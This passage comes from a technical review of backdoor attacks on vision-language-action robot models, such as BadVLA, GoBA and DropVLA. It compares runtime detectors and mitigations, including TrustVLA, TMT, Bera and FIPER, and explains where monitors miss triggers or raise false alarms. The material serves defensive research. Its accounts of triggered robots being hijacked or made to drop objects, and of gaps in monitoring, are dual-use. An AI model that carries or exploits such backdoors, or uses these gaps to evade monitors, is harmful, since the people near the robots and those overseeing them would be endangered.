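These values don't measure how confident the robot is in what it sees. As *OpenVLA* describes, robot training computes the loss only on action tokens, so it never teaches the head to produce meaningful scores for image patches. Fu and colleagues therefore don't treat EU as a probability and only compare its pattern with the pattern in clean rollouts.

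In models with the BadVLA and INFUSE backdoors, they found that the trigger makes uncertainty vary unusually widely across tokens in the early layers and unusually little across the image in the late layers. They measured the late-layer effect over the last five layers for both attacks on the LIBERO suites, except for BadVLA on LIBERO-10. In every case, the 95% confidence interval for the spread of uncertainty in triggered rollouts lay entirely below the clean average.

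Fu and colleagues suggest that the trigger increases the evidence at all the affected tokens by a common factor, plus small differences. As an invented example, suppose two patches have evidence $V$ and $4V$, with uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.17. If the trigger multiplies the evidence for both by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.083 and 0.024. The gap between them shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06, even though the larger uncertainty is now 3.5 times the smaller one, up from twice. Under this explanation, the uncertainties look more uniform because both are close to zero, so the uniformity may be mostly another sign of strong evidence.

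TrustVLA's alarm doesn't directly use the spread in the late layers. It uses five other statistics:

- the mean uncertainty over all layers and tokens
- the lowest uncertainty at any layer and token
- the logarithm of the largest total evidence at any layer
- the logarithm of the average total evidence in the late layers
- the standard deviation of uncertainty across image patches at layer 0

TrustVLA standardises each statistic using its centre and scale in clean data, reverses the sign of the first two so that higher values mean higher risk, and adds all five. It raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a high quantile of the clean sums plus a margin based on their median absolute deviation.

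Four of the five statistics reflect the amount of evidence, because uncertainty falls whenever evidence rises. The fifth measures how uneven the uncertainty is at the start of the backbone. TrustVLA is therefore best suited to backdoors that produce unusually strong evidence, and it could miss one that steers the robot without such evidence. In *TMT*'s comparison, TrustVLA flagged every BadVLA rollout, but it flagged a larger share of clean rollouts than of GoBA rollouts.

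### How TrustVLA performed in its own tests

Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on OpenVLA in four LIBERO suites, with 500 clean and 500 triggered rollouts per suite for each attack. It detected all 2,000 triggered INFUSE rollouts and 1,989 of the 2,000 triggered BadVLA rollouts, and all 11 misses were in LIBERO-Goal. It raised no false alarms in the 2,000 clean rollouts for each attack.

INFUSE's backdoor still left a detectable trace in the features after Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean data. The success rates discussed earlier left open whether such a trace would remain. The result doesn't establish what fine-tuning does to BadVLA's features, because the BadVLA models in this test had not gone through the same fine-tuning.

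TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 independent rollouts, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.15% for rollouts like those in the test. The clean episodes used to set its threshold came from the same family of benchmark tasks, so the tests don't measure how often it would raise false alarms in a new kitchen.

The amount of clean data matters too. In a separate test on saved features, Fu and colleagues set the threshold from 5 to 40 clean samples, drawn at random 200 times. They compared TrustVLA's score with a simple Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features. Both methods detected every triggered sample, but their false-alarm rates differed:

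| Clean samples | False alarms, TrustVLA's score | False alarms, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 3.0% |

These rates are for single samples, so they can't be compared with the rates for whole rollouts. With 40 clean samples, TrustVLA's score has little advantage over the generic distance. The two attacks seem to change the features so much that a user with enough clean data doesn't need a specially designed score to detect them.

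Fu and colleagues also checked whether TrustVLA reacts to any unusual patch. They tested a model with the BadVLA backdoor on one LIBERO-Spatial task, adding either a white patch in the top left corner of the image or a grey patch in the centre, each covering 10% of the image. The robot completed all 20 episodes with each patch, and TrustVLA raised no alarms. This suggests that it responds to the backdoor's effect rather than just to a patch. But 20 episodes without an alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, and a plain patch is a much smaller change than a new object or room.

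On clean rollouts, monitoring took an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds per query, depending on the suite, while the robot model took 103 to 114 milliseconds. The monitoring times aren't directly comparable with TMT's 3.35 milliseconds, which covers only its token branch and may come from different hardware.

### What different layers can reveal

A monitor on the perception module's output is enough to detect BadVLA, but it can't detect a trigger phrase. A monitor on the backbone's input can check for unusual words, but the model combines DropVLA's word and red dot only in later layers.

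Deeper layers add no information about the trigger, but they may make it easier to detect by amplifying the features that change the robot's actions or by reducing irrelevant differences between scenes. *TMT* tested each branch alone on OpenVLA-OFT. For familiar tasks, the detector learned from clean rollouts of all the test tasks, and for unseen tasks it learned from three tasks and faced seven others. Each cell gives the detection rate, followed by the false-alarm rate:

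| Attack and tasks | Token branch | Transition branch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, familiar | 100% / 1.0% | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 1.6% |
| BadVLA, unseen | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.6% |
| GoBA, familiar | 95.4% / 0.4% | 88.8% / 0.2% | 95.4% / 0.6% |
| GoBA, unseen | 0.6% / 1.1% | 83.4% / 7.4% | 83.4% / 8.6% |
| DropVLA, familiar | 100% / 1.3% | 72.0% / 0% | 100% / 1.3% |
| DropVLA, unseen | 15.2% / 0% | 73.6% / 0% | 73.6% / 0% |

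On familiar tasks, the backbone's input was enough to detect nearly every triggered rollout. On unseen tasks, the token branch almost completely failed against GoBA, while the transition branch still caught most triggered rollouts. The token branch's results fit the argument in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) that detectors based on the density of normal features, or on distance from them, memorise the tasks they were trained on.

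Combining the branches never caught more triggered rollouts than the better branch alone. The false-alarm rates added up because the two branches never raised false alarms on the same clean rollout. The benefit of using both is that the user doesn't have to predict which will work better. The combination was also faster in some cases, such as on familiar DropVLA tasks, where the average delay was 2.4 queries, compared with 9.5 for the token branch alone.

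The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the token branch averages over all tokens, while the transition branch uses only those with the largest errors and monitors a depth chosen after an incident. To measure the effect of depth, researchers would have to apply the same score at each layer without using an incident to choose the layer.

The detection timing is stronger evidence that the transition branch responds to something other than the arm's later movement. On unseen GoBA tasks, its average delay was 0.28 queries. Delays are whole numbers, so at least 72% of its detections came on the query in which the trigger appeared, before the backdoor could have moved the arm. The branch may still have been reacting to the box as an unfamiliar object. *TMT* doesn't place a harmless new object in the scene to test this.

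Studies of ordinary robot failures compare layers more systematically. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) blocked part of the camera's view in five LIBERO-10 tasks, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. It then used the model's features to predict whether a failure was near. Of the three layers sampled, layer 16 gave the best result, with an AUC of 0.97 for a linear classifier trained on labelled failures, and accuracy didn't rise steadily with depth.

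At the same layer, a simpler monitor based on a single mean direction had an AUC of 0.65, so the choice of score greatly affected detection. Disagreement between the robot's actions had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, which supports monitoring internal features instead of outputs alone. But the study trained and tested its classifiers on the same tasks, and a defender has no labelled triggered examples to train on.

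*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) trained a failure detector on each of OpenVLA's 32 layers, again on LIBERO-10. Layers 20 to 31 were generally better and more stable than early ones, but balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on failures and successes) differed by only about three percentage points among the good layers. Averaging the features of all the layers did at least as well as the best single layer, with a balanced accuracy of 85.2% on familiar tasks and 83.4% on unseen ones. A user may therefore not need to choose a layer to detect ordinary failures, but this might not hold for backdoors such as GoBA, which leave the robot's movements competent.

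Backdoor research on classifiers suggests that no single layer is best for detecting every attack. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) measured how well a Mahalanobis-style score separated triggered from clean sentences at each of the 12 layers of BERT, a language model trained here to classify film reviews. The best layer differed among six attacks. The plots in *FLARE*, discussed earlier, suggest the same for image classifiers.

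Monitoring every layer separately can raise the overall false-alarm rate. If each of 32 monitors wrongly flagged 1% of clean rollouts, and their errors were independent, about 28% of clean rollouts would cause a false alarm. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%, which would make it less sensitive to triggers. TMT avoids this by choosing one depth, and TrustVLA by combining its statistics into one score.

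A defender might also be able to choose a layer without waiting for an incident. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) found that, in image classifiers, clean and poisoned features tend to differ most at or near the layer that contributes most to classifying clean images correctly. The defender can find that layer using only clean images, then use cosine similarity to compare a new input's features at that layer with those of a few clean images. A VLA has no such classes, so researchers would first have to define a comparable layer for robot actions, then test whether triggered and clean features differ most there.

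## Telling a trigger from an unfamiliar scene or task

Bera, TMT and TrustVLA all learn what normal features look like, so each may raise an alarm over anything missing from its clean data, whether that is a trigger, a new mug on the table, a new task or a failed grasp. Feature-based detection works only if the monitor can distinguish triggers from these ordinary changes.

### Novelty, failure and an active backdoor

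A novelty detector measures how unlike its training data an input is. A failure predictor estimates whether the robot will fail at the user's task. A backdoor detector has to determine whether a trigger is changing what the robot does. The correct answers can differ within a single rollout:

| Rollout | Unfamiliar input? | Will the user's task fail? | Active backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless new object is on the table, and the robot works around it | Yes | No | No |
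| The robot fumbles a familiar task with no trigger in view | Perhaps, once the arm is out of place | Probably | No |
| A trigger sends the robot smoothly towards the wrong goal | Depends on the trigger | Yes | Yes |

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that a pure novelty detector reacts to any new situation, including ones the robot can handle. Their failure predictor, FIPER, therefore predicts a failure only when two warnings occur together. The first comes from random network distillation (RND), in which a small network is trained to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is accurate only on data like the training data, so its error serves as a novelty score. FIPER computes this score from the robot model's own image features. For the second warning, it samples many possible action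 chunks for the same image and measures their entropy. The entropy is high when the samples are scattered and low when they cluster around a few clear options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

FIPER adds up each score over recent queries and compares the sums with thresholds set on 50 successful rollouts in simulation, or 10 on a real robot. Across five tasks, some in altered scenes, it caught 91% of failed rollouts and wrongly flagged 35% of successful ones. When either sum alone could raise an alarm, it caught every failure but wrongly flagged 95% of the successes. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms, but the proof covers only successful rollouts from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it does not guarantee that limit in an unfamiliar scene.

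*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the LogpZO score. A network learns to turn clean observations (image features and the robot's state) into standard Gaussian noise, and the score is the squared length of the noise vector it produces from a new observation. If clean observations were normally distributed and the network were perfect, the score would be the squared Mahalanobis distance.

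Xu and colleagues tested LogpZO and several other scores on a two-armed robot. For a towel-folding task, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. For a task of wiping up a spill, they replaced the white and grey training towels with a green one. Most of the scores did worse when their thresholds came only from familiar scenes, and in some cases they flagged nearly every successful rollout. In simulation, by contrast, thresholds from familiar scenes still worked after the researchers raised the camera 10 cm mid-rollout. Setting new thresholds from successful rollouts in the changed scene helped on the real robot, but a user facing a new task doesn't have such rollouts yet.

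Xu and colleagues note that even the successful rollouts in the changed scenes were often slow or jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. That is reasonable for a failure predictor, but an alarm on a clumsy clean rollout is a false alarm for a backdoor detector, whether or not the rollout succeeds.

TMT seems not to mistake a robot's clumsiness for a trigger. The backdoored DropVLA model in *TMT* fails at 6% of clean LIBERO-10 rollouts. The percentages reported for the test on unseen tasks are consistent with 250 clean rollouts. About 15 of these would have failed at the 6% rate, but TMT flagged none of the 250. DropVLA is a demanding case because it makes the gripper open and the robot repeat its grasp, which looks much like ordinary clumsiness.

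The reverse problem arises when a triggered robot moves fluently towards the wrong goal. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between attacks that only make the robot deviate and attacks that hijack it for a chosen purpose. A hijacked robot still fails at the user's task, so a perfect failure predictor would flag it. The GoBA model in *TMT* completed its original task in 0.4% of triggered rollouts and 95% of clean ones, so such a predictor would flag 99.6% of triggered rollouts and 5% of clean ones.

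Existing failure predictors don't check progress towards the user's goal. FIPER and LogpZO detect unfamiliar observations or uncertain actions. A robot trained on demonstrations of picking up a box and carrying it across the table may have little uncertainty about its actions, and FIPER would then raise no alarm even if the box looked unfamiliar.

### Ten other detectors on tasks they had not seen

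*TMT* includes the broadest published test of these methods against robot backdoors. The researchers fitted each detector on clean rollouts from three randomly chosen LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other seven, using OpenVLA-OFT models with the BadVLA, GoBA or DropVLA backdoor. The reported percentages are consistent with 350 clean and 350 triggered rollouts each for BadVLA and GoBA, but 250 of each for DropVLA, so the DropVLA test may have used only five of the seven tasks. The tasks were new to the detectors but not to the robot models, which complete about 95% of clean rollouts on this suite. A task that was also new to the robot might produce more unusual features and more false alarms.

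Five of the ten competitors were designed to find backdoors: TrustVLA, DeDe, DUP-MS, STRIP and TeCo. STRIP disturbs the input in several ways and measures how much the model's predictions vary. TeCo compares how severe different kinds of image damage must be before the prediction changes. The other five, RND, LogpZO, FIPER, ReDiffuser and Deep SVDD, look for anomalies or failures. ReDiffuser uses RND as a measure of confidence, and Deep SVDD measures a feature's distance from the centre of a sphere fitted around clean features.

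Several of these methods had to be adapted. RND used only the robot's state, such as the position of the arm, and not the camera image. FIPER used only its novelty score, so the comparison doesn't test its rule of two warnings. Each cell gives the AUC, then the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.770; 22.57% / 0% | 0.940; 4% / 0% | 0.749; 0.8% / 2% |
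| TeCo | 0.251; 0.57% / 7.71% | 0.662; 5.71% / 0.86% | 0.673; 6% / 1.6% |
| DeDe | 0.535; 0.57% / 3.43% | 0.631; 2% / 6.86% | 0.367; 0% / 0% |
| DUP-MS | 0.001; 0% / 0.29% | 0.841; 4.86% / 0% | 0.570; 1.6% / 2% |
| TrustVLA | 1.000; 100% / 0.57% | 0.268; 18% / 50.86% | 0.475; 0.4% / 0.4% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.033; 0% / 43.71% | 0.336; 42.86% / 42.86% | 0.638; 20% / 16.8% |
| RND | 0.448; 1.43% / 8.57% | 0.189; 0.57% / 37.43% | 0.592; 16.8% / 30.4% |
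| ReDiffuser | 1.000; 100% / 4% | 0.626; 15.14% / 0.29% | 0.716; 22.8% / 0% |
| LogpZO | 0.503; 0% / 2.86% | 0.138; 0.29% / 41.43% | 0.315; 10% / 40% |
| FIPER (novelty score only) | 0.000; 0% / 1.71% | 0.297; 5.14% / 1.14% | 0.955; 26% / 0% |
| TMT | 1.000; 100% / 0.57% | 0.983; 83.43% / 8.57% | 1.000; 73.6% / 0% |

TMT had the highest or joint-highest AUC and detection rate for all three attacks. A suitable detector can easily catch BadVLA even on new tasks, and TrustVLA matched TMT exactly on this attack. But none of the ten other detectors was useful against GoBA or DropVLA. Deep SVDD, which had the second-highest detection rate on GoBA, flagged clean rollouts as often as triggered ones.

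TrustVLA flagged 18% of triggered GoBA rollouts and 50.86% of clean ones, so an alarm made a trigger less likely. When the researchers fitted it on all the tasks, its false-alarm rate fell to 22.2%, but its detection rate barely changed, at 18.6%. Unfamiliar tasks may therefore account for many of the false alarms, but not for the missed attacks. Fu and colleagues designed TrustVLA for visual triggers confined to a small part of the image, including physical objects such as GoBA's box. They don't claim that it works under severe scene changes or on triggers outside the image, such as the word in DropVLA's trigger.

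### What a new task does to the scores

Some detectors appear to have responded to the task instead of the trigger. On GoBA, Deep SVDD flagged exactly three sevenths of the clean rollouts and three sevenths of the triggered ones, and its detections all came on the query in which the trigger appeared. This would happen if it flagged every rollout of three tasks and none of the other four. TrustVLA showed a similar pattern on another VLA, VLA-Adapter, flagging exactly half of the clean rollouts and half of the triggered ones.

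A simple model with invented numbers shows how new tasks can have this effect. Suppose a detector's score has a standard deviation of 1 among clean rollouts of familiar tasks, and a trigger adds 3 to it. The AUC is 0.98. Now suppose each new task adds its own amount to the scores of clean and triggered rollouts alike, and these amounts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 across tasks. The AUC over all new tasks falls to

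$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2(1+5^2)}}\right)\approx 0.66$$

A threshold that flags 1% of clean rollouts on familiar tasks would flag 32% of clean rollouts on new tasks and 55% of triggered rollouts.

In this model the AUC can't fall below 0.5, because the trigger always raises the score. *TMT* measured AUCs below 0.5 on unseen tasks. With detectors fitted on all the tasks, the AUC against GoBA was 0.972 for RND, 0.985 for LogpZO and 0.976 for FIPER's novelty score. On unseen tasks it was 0.189, 0.138 and 0.297, so clean rollouts of new tasks usually got higher anomaly scores than triggered rollouts did.

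The ranking may have reversed because a GoBA robot heads for the box whatever its instruction, so it may never reach the unfamiliar positions that a clean rollout passes through while completing a new task. This would explain RND's result in particular, since RND used only the robot's state. *TMT* suggests more generally that GoBA's coherent behaviour makes it hard for detectors of abnormal execution to find, but doesn't examine the reversal.

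TMT's token branch failed differently, by missing triggers on unseen tasks. Its detection rate fell from 95.4% on familiar tasks to 0.57% on unseen ones for GoBA, and from 100% to 15.2% for DropVLA. It raised few false alarms, flagging only 1.14% of clean GoBA rollouts and no clean DropVLA rollouts. *TMT* doesn't report the branch's own AUC on unseen tasks, so it is unclear whether the branch's scores no longer separated clean and triggered rollouts or the threshold was too high.

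The transition branch kept most of its detections on new tasks, but its false alarms also depended on the attack. It flagged 7.43% of clean GoBA rollouts and none of the clean rollouts for BadVLA or DropVLA. TMT selects a backbone depth separately for each backdoor, and features at the depth it selected for GoBA may respond more to new tasks. Researchers could test whether the branch's GoBA detections reflect the backdoor or just an unfamiliar box by showing the trigger box and an equally unfamiliar harmless box to both the backdoored model and an untampered one. A backdoor detector should react only when the backdoored model is shown the trigger box.

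### High AUCs with few detections

STRIP had an AUC of 0.940 on unseen GoBA tasks but detected only 4% of triggered rollouts, which suggests that its threshold was far too high. If STRIP's scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.94 would mean that the trigger raises the mean score by 2.2 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 5% of clean rollouts would then catch 71% of triggered ones. A threshold that catches only 4% would be almost 4 standard deviations above the clean mean and would flag about one clean rollout in 25,000.

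With STRIP fitted on all the tasks, the AUC was almost the same, at 0.949, but the detection rate was 80.4%, with 3% false alarms. The missed attacks on unseen tasks were therefore mostly due to a badly placed threshold. The researchers can tell that a lower threshold would have been better because they know which test rollouts were clean. A defender would need clean rollouts from the new tasks to place the threshold correctly.

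TMT has a milder form of the same problem. On DropVLA, it ranked virtually every triggered rollout above every clean one (AUC 1.000), but its thresholds missed 26.4% of the triggered rollouts.

DUP-MS had an AUC of 0.001 on BadVLA because it scored triggered rollouts as more normal than clean ones, and it caught none of them. Reversing the score would raise the AUC on BadVLA to 0.999 but reduce it on GoBA from 0.841 to 0.159, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. It is safer to raise an alarm for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Setting both thresholds requires only clean data, but each must be stricter to keep the total false-alarm rate the same.

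Whether triggers raise or lower a novelty score can also depend on the task. On familiar tasks, FIPER's score usually ranked triggered BadVLA rollouts above clean ones, with an AUC of 0.894. On unseen tasks, the ranking reversed, with an AUC of 0.000. Deep SVDD's AUC also fell, from 0.725 to 0.033. A defender who had found that triggers raise the score on familiar tasks would have been wrong to assume the same for unseen tasks.

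Detection rates can mislead too, because a rollout counts as detected if an alarm comes at any time, even before the trigger appears. On unseen DropVLA tasks, TrustVLA's detection rate of 0.4% fits one rollout in 250. *TMT* lists no delay for it because no alarm came at or after the trigger's onset, so that one detection was a false alarm raised before the trigger appeared.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

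*TMT* repeatedly describes its comparison as "post-hoc", and once as a "reanalysis", but doesn't explain either word. A post-hoc analysis is normally one that researchers decided on after seeing the data. If TMT's settings or thresholds were chosen that way, its results are probably too favourable, but the label alone doesn't show that they were.

The false-alarm rates are another reason for caution, because several detectors raised more false alarms when fitted on all the tasks than when fitted on three, the opposite of what would be expected. DUP-MS flagged 62% to 64% of clean rollouts when it had data from all the tasks, but at most 2% on tasks it had never seen. TeCo flagged 41% to 64% with data from all the tasks and 0.9% to 8% on unseen ones. The researchers may have set the thresholds differently in the two experiments, but they don't say so. Comparisons between detectors within one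 experiment are therefore more reliable than changes in detection rate between the two. AUCs are unaffected because they don't depend on the threshold.

The backbone depth that TMT monitors was also chosen using an incident on a familiar task, while the other detectors had only clean rollouts. A single confirmed incident might have helped some of them too. For example, a user of DUP-MS could have learned from it that the trigger lowers the score. A fairer comparison would either give every detector an incident or test TMT with a depth chosen from clean data alone.

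The ranking of the competitors changes with the robot model. The researchers repeated the GoBA test on unseen tasks with VLA-Adapter and π0.5, and describe the results as preliminary:

| Detector | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 83.43% / 8.57% | 87.67% / 0% | 83.33% / 0.67% |
| FIPER (novelty score only) | 5.14% / 1.14% | 86.67% / 8% | 31% / 8% |
| ReDiffuser | 15.14% / 0.29% | 13.67% / 6.67% | 79.67% / 1.33% |
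| DUP-MS | 4.86% / 0% | 62.33% / 13% | 67% / 6.33% |

TMT detects a similar share of triggered rollouts on all three models, which is good evidence that its performance doesn't depend on a peculiarity of OpenVLA-OFT. However, its large lead over other detectors is specific to OpenVLA-OFT. On π0.5, FIPER's novelty score detected only one percentage point fewer triggered rollouts than TMT, and on VLA-Adapter, ReDiffuser had a slightly higher AUC than TMT (0.972 against 0.963). A detector that failed on OpenVLA-OFT might therefore still work on a different robot model.

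In a small test on a physical robot, the researchers ran π0.5 with the GoBA backdoor on a WidowX arm. They fitted the detectors on two pick-and-place tasks and tested them on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. TMT and RND detected every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms. DUP-MS, ReDiffuser and FIPER's novelty score also detected every triggered rollout, but with false-alarm rates of 66.67%, 16.67% and 26.67%, respectively. TrustVLA detected none of them. The researchers left out STRIP and TeCo because both need several runs of the robot model for each image, which takes too long on a real arm.

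RND's perfect score suggests that this test was easier than the simulated one. RND's only input was the robot's state, so the arm's movements alone must have been enough to reveal the attack. The new tasks probably required movements much like those in the fitting data, while the attack's movements differed. The test therefore shows that TMT can work on a physical arm, but it is weak evidence that a monitor needs internal features or can handle a very different task. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 clean rollouts, and even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

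No independent group appears to have replicated TMT's results, although its developers supply their code. Their tests partly replicate Fu and colleagues' work, since TrustVLA detected every triggered BadVLA rollout on LIBERO-10 in both studies, with few or no false alarms. The GoBA results show that this agreement is weak evidence about other attacks. *TMT* doesn't include INFUSE, the other attack that TrustVLA detected reliably in Fu and colleagues' tests, so that result still comes from only one group.

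### How many alarms would be real

*TMT*'s tests used equal numbers of clean and triggered rollouts, but triggers would presumably be rare on a working robot. Suppose that one rollout in 10,000 contains a trigger and that a detector performs as TMT did against BadVLA on unseen tasks, with full detection and 0.57% false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is then

$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{1\times 0.0001}{1\times 0.0001+0.0057\times 0.9999}\approx 0.017$$

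In a million rollouts, the detector would raise 100 real alarms and about 5,700 false ones, so 1.7% of its alarms would be real. In *TMT*'s test, more than 99% of the same detector's alarms were real.

This figure is uncertain because the 0.57% false-alarm rate comes from two false alarms in 350 clean rollouts. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.16% to 2.1%, so the share of alarms that are real could be between 0.5% and 6%. With TMT's rates for GoBA, about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

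The 0% false-alarm rate for DropVLA comes from only 250 rollouts, so the true rate could still be 1.2%, in which case only 0.6% of alarms would be real. For at least half of alarms to be real at this base rate, the false-alarm rate must be no more than about one in 10,000. Demonstrating that would take about 30,000 clean rollouts without a false alarm.

After an alarm, an operator could get more evidence by running the same task again. If false alarms were independent of one another, a second alarm would raise the probability of a trigger from 1.7% to about 75%. But an unfamiliar task or object would still be there on the second run, and if it caused the first alarm, it would probably cause another. How much a repeat helps depends on whether false alarms are scattered at random or concentrated in a few tasks. *TMT* doesn't break its false alarms down by task, so the 30 on clean GoBA rollouts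 could be spread over all seven tasks or account for most of the rollouts of a single task.

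## Turning an alarm into safe robot behaviour

An alarm prevents harm only if it changes what the robot does. The robot can stop, a person or another model can take over, or software can remove the trigger from the camera image so that the robot can carry on. The owner can also retrain the model. Retraining can wait until the robot is not in use, but the other responses have to begin within a few actions of the trigger appearing.

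### How much time an alarm leaves

On unseen tasks, TMT's average delay was 0 queries for BadVLA, 0.28 for GoBA and 5.68 for DropVLA. *TMT* doesn't state how many actions the robot carried out per query. Kim and colleagues' LIBERO setting for the same model is eight, and *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the control rate as 20 steps a second. If those figures apply, one query would cover 0.4 seconds.

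| Attack | Average delay in queries | In control steps | In seconds | Triggered rollouts with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GoBA | 0.28 | 2 | 0.1 | 16.6% |
| DropVLA | 5.68 | 45 | 2.3 | 26.4% |

A trigger that appears while the arm is carrying out a chunk has no effect until the next query, because the model computed that chunk's actions from a clean image. If the detection delay is zero and the controller waits for the monitor's result, it can therefore discard the first triggered chunk before the arm carries out any of it.

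A delay of a tenth of a second is also short enough against GoBA's long series of movements. The DropVLA delay is much more serious, because an object dropped from 20 cm lands in 0.2 seconds. The average alarm comes about two seconds too late if the robot is already holding something when the trigger appears, but it may still prevent the drop if the robot hasn't grasped anything yet. Delays measured from the trigger's onset therefore don't show how many drops an alarm would have prevented.

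The averages also cover only rollouts with an alarm. TMT's average delay for GoBA was 3.12 queries on familiar tasks, and it may look faster on unseen tasks only because it missed the rollouts it would have caught late. If each missed DropVLA rollout continued for 40 queries after the trigger appeared, counting those as delays of 40 would raise the average from 5.68 to about 15 queries, or 6 seconds. The share of triggered rollouts caught within one query would be more useful for designing an emergency stop.

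Delays also vary with the robot model. Against GoBA, TMT's average delay was 0.85 queries on π0.5 but 9.92 on VLA-Adapter. With chunks of eight actions, 9.92 queries would last 4 seconds. On a physical two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues use chunks of 25 actions at 25 steps a second, so a one-query delay there means one second of triggered movement.

### Stopping and handing over

Stopping the robot is the simplest response because it doesn't require knowing what or where the trigger is. It prevents the attacker from using the robot for another purpose, but the user's task still fails. An attack like BadVLA, which aims only to make the task fail, therefore still partly succeeds.

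The usual measures don't distinguish a safe halt from a dangerous failure. Fu and colleagues define attack success as the share of clean task success that the robot loses when the trigger is present. A robot that stopped safely at every trigger would therefore have an attack success rate of 100%, the same as one that threw its load. This means the recovery figures for TrustVLA can't be compared with the benefit of simply stopping.

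How the robot halts also matters. If the controller cuts power to the gripper, the robot may drop what it is holding, which is what the attacker in DropVLA wants. Holding the arm still with the gripper closed would usually be safer, though not if, for example, the arm is holding a pan over a flame.

Handing control to a person starts with the same halt, because the robot has to wait while someone works out what is happening. The studies of Bera, TMT and TrustVLA don't test a human takeover. *VLA Handover* (2026) tests a failure predictor that passes control from a small model on the robot to a larger one on a server. It deals with ordinary failures. The switch would help against a backdoor only if the larger model didn't have the same backdoor, and two models trained on the same poisoned demonstrations might well share it.

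A handover takes time even when no person is involved. On LIBERO-Object, successful episodes with a handover took a median of 306 steps, more than the 280 the benchmark normally allows. At the normal limit, the robot succeeded in 82.4% of episodes with handover available and 82.0% without it, so the researchers allowed more steps in their tests.

### Removing the trigger from the image

Image repair aims to let the robot finish the user's task. Bera hides the patches it has flagged, and a decoder redraws the picture from the vision encoder's feature for the whole original picture and separate features for the patches that remain visible. The robot model then acts on the redrawn picture. Li and colleagues train the decoder in advance on pictures from the robot's own tasks. They hide 5% to 25% of the patches at random and minimise the squared difference between the redrawn picture and the original.

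Bera's design resembles DeDe's, but it hides only suspicious patches instead of random ones, so it keeps more of the detail the robot needs. The whole-picture feature still comes from the triggered image, so some information about the trigger reaches the decoder, which may be a weakness. However, a decoder trained only on ordinary scenes would probably still fill the hidden patches with table or background.

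Li and colleagues tested Bera only on physical robots, with 30 trials per task and no simulated benchmark. Averaged over four tasks, the share of triggered trials in which the robot took the unsafe action fell from 93.3% to 5.0% on OpenVLA and from 93.3% to 8.3% on DexGraspVLA. But avoiding the unsafe action is easier than completing the task. DexGraspVLA did what the user wanted in 74.2% of triggered trials with Bera and 34.2% with DeDe, the next best method, compared with 87.5% of clean trials without any defence. In about 17.5% of triggered trials with Bera, the robot apparently neither carried out the attack nor completed the task.

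Bera's results depend on redrawing the flagged patches as well as finding them. When Li and colleagues blanked out the patches instead, its combined score for clean success and attack prevention fell from 87.5 to 68.3.

Bera had to repair only one picture per trial. TrustVLA works on robots that receive a new image at every query, and it also checks whether it has found the right region. After an alarm it takes these steps:

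1. It looks for patches that receive much more attention in the backbone's deep layers than on average over all layers, and keeps the top eight as candidates.
2. It builds small regions around them, each covering at most 16 of the image's 256 patches.
3. It temporarily hides each region and computes the alarm score again.
4. It rejects every region whose removal leaves the score above the alarm threshold. From the rest, it picks one that lowers the score a lot for its size.
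5. It fills in that region to match its surroundings, a technique called inpainting, and passes the repaired image to the robot model.

If $R$ is the alarm score, $\tau$ the threshold and $M_S(X)$ the image $X$ with region $S$ hidden, TrustVLA accepts a region only if

$$R\big(M_S(X)\big)\le\tau$$

If no region meets this condition, the robot halts. Fu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

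Attention alone does not reliably locate the trigger. In a separate test with 200 triggered BadVLA episodes per suite, the robot succeeded in 74.0% of episodes when TrustVLA chose regions by attention only, and in 88.4% with the full method.

In the main simulated tests, TrustVLA reduced average attack success from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE. With the INFUSE trigger present, the robot completed between 86.6% and 97.4% of its tasks, depending on the suite. The BadVLA results appear below, next to a version in which Fu and colleagues gave the repair step the trigger's true position:

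| Suite | Clean success with TrustVLA | Triggered success with TrustVLA | Triggered success, true position given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.2% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.0% | 90.6% | 97.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 97.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.8% | 84.0% | 91.6% |

Fu and colleagues also put the BadVLA backdoor into π0.5 and ran the model on a physical arm with six joints and two cameras. The trigger was a purple wooden block. One task was to put toy strawberries in a bowl, and the other was to place an orange block on a plate and stack a red one on top. With the trigger present, the robot succeeded in 1 of 30 trials on each task. TrustVLA raised the number of successes to 15 of 30 for the strawberries and 24 of 30 for the blocks.

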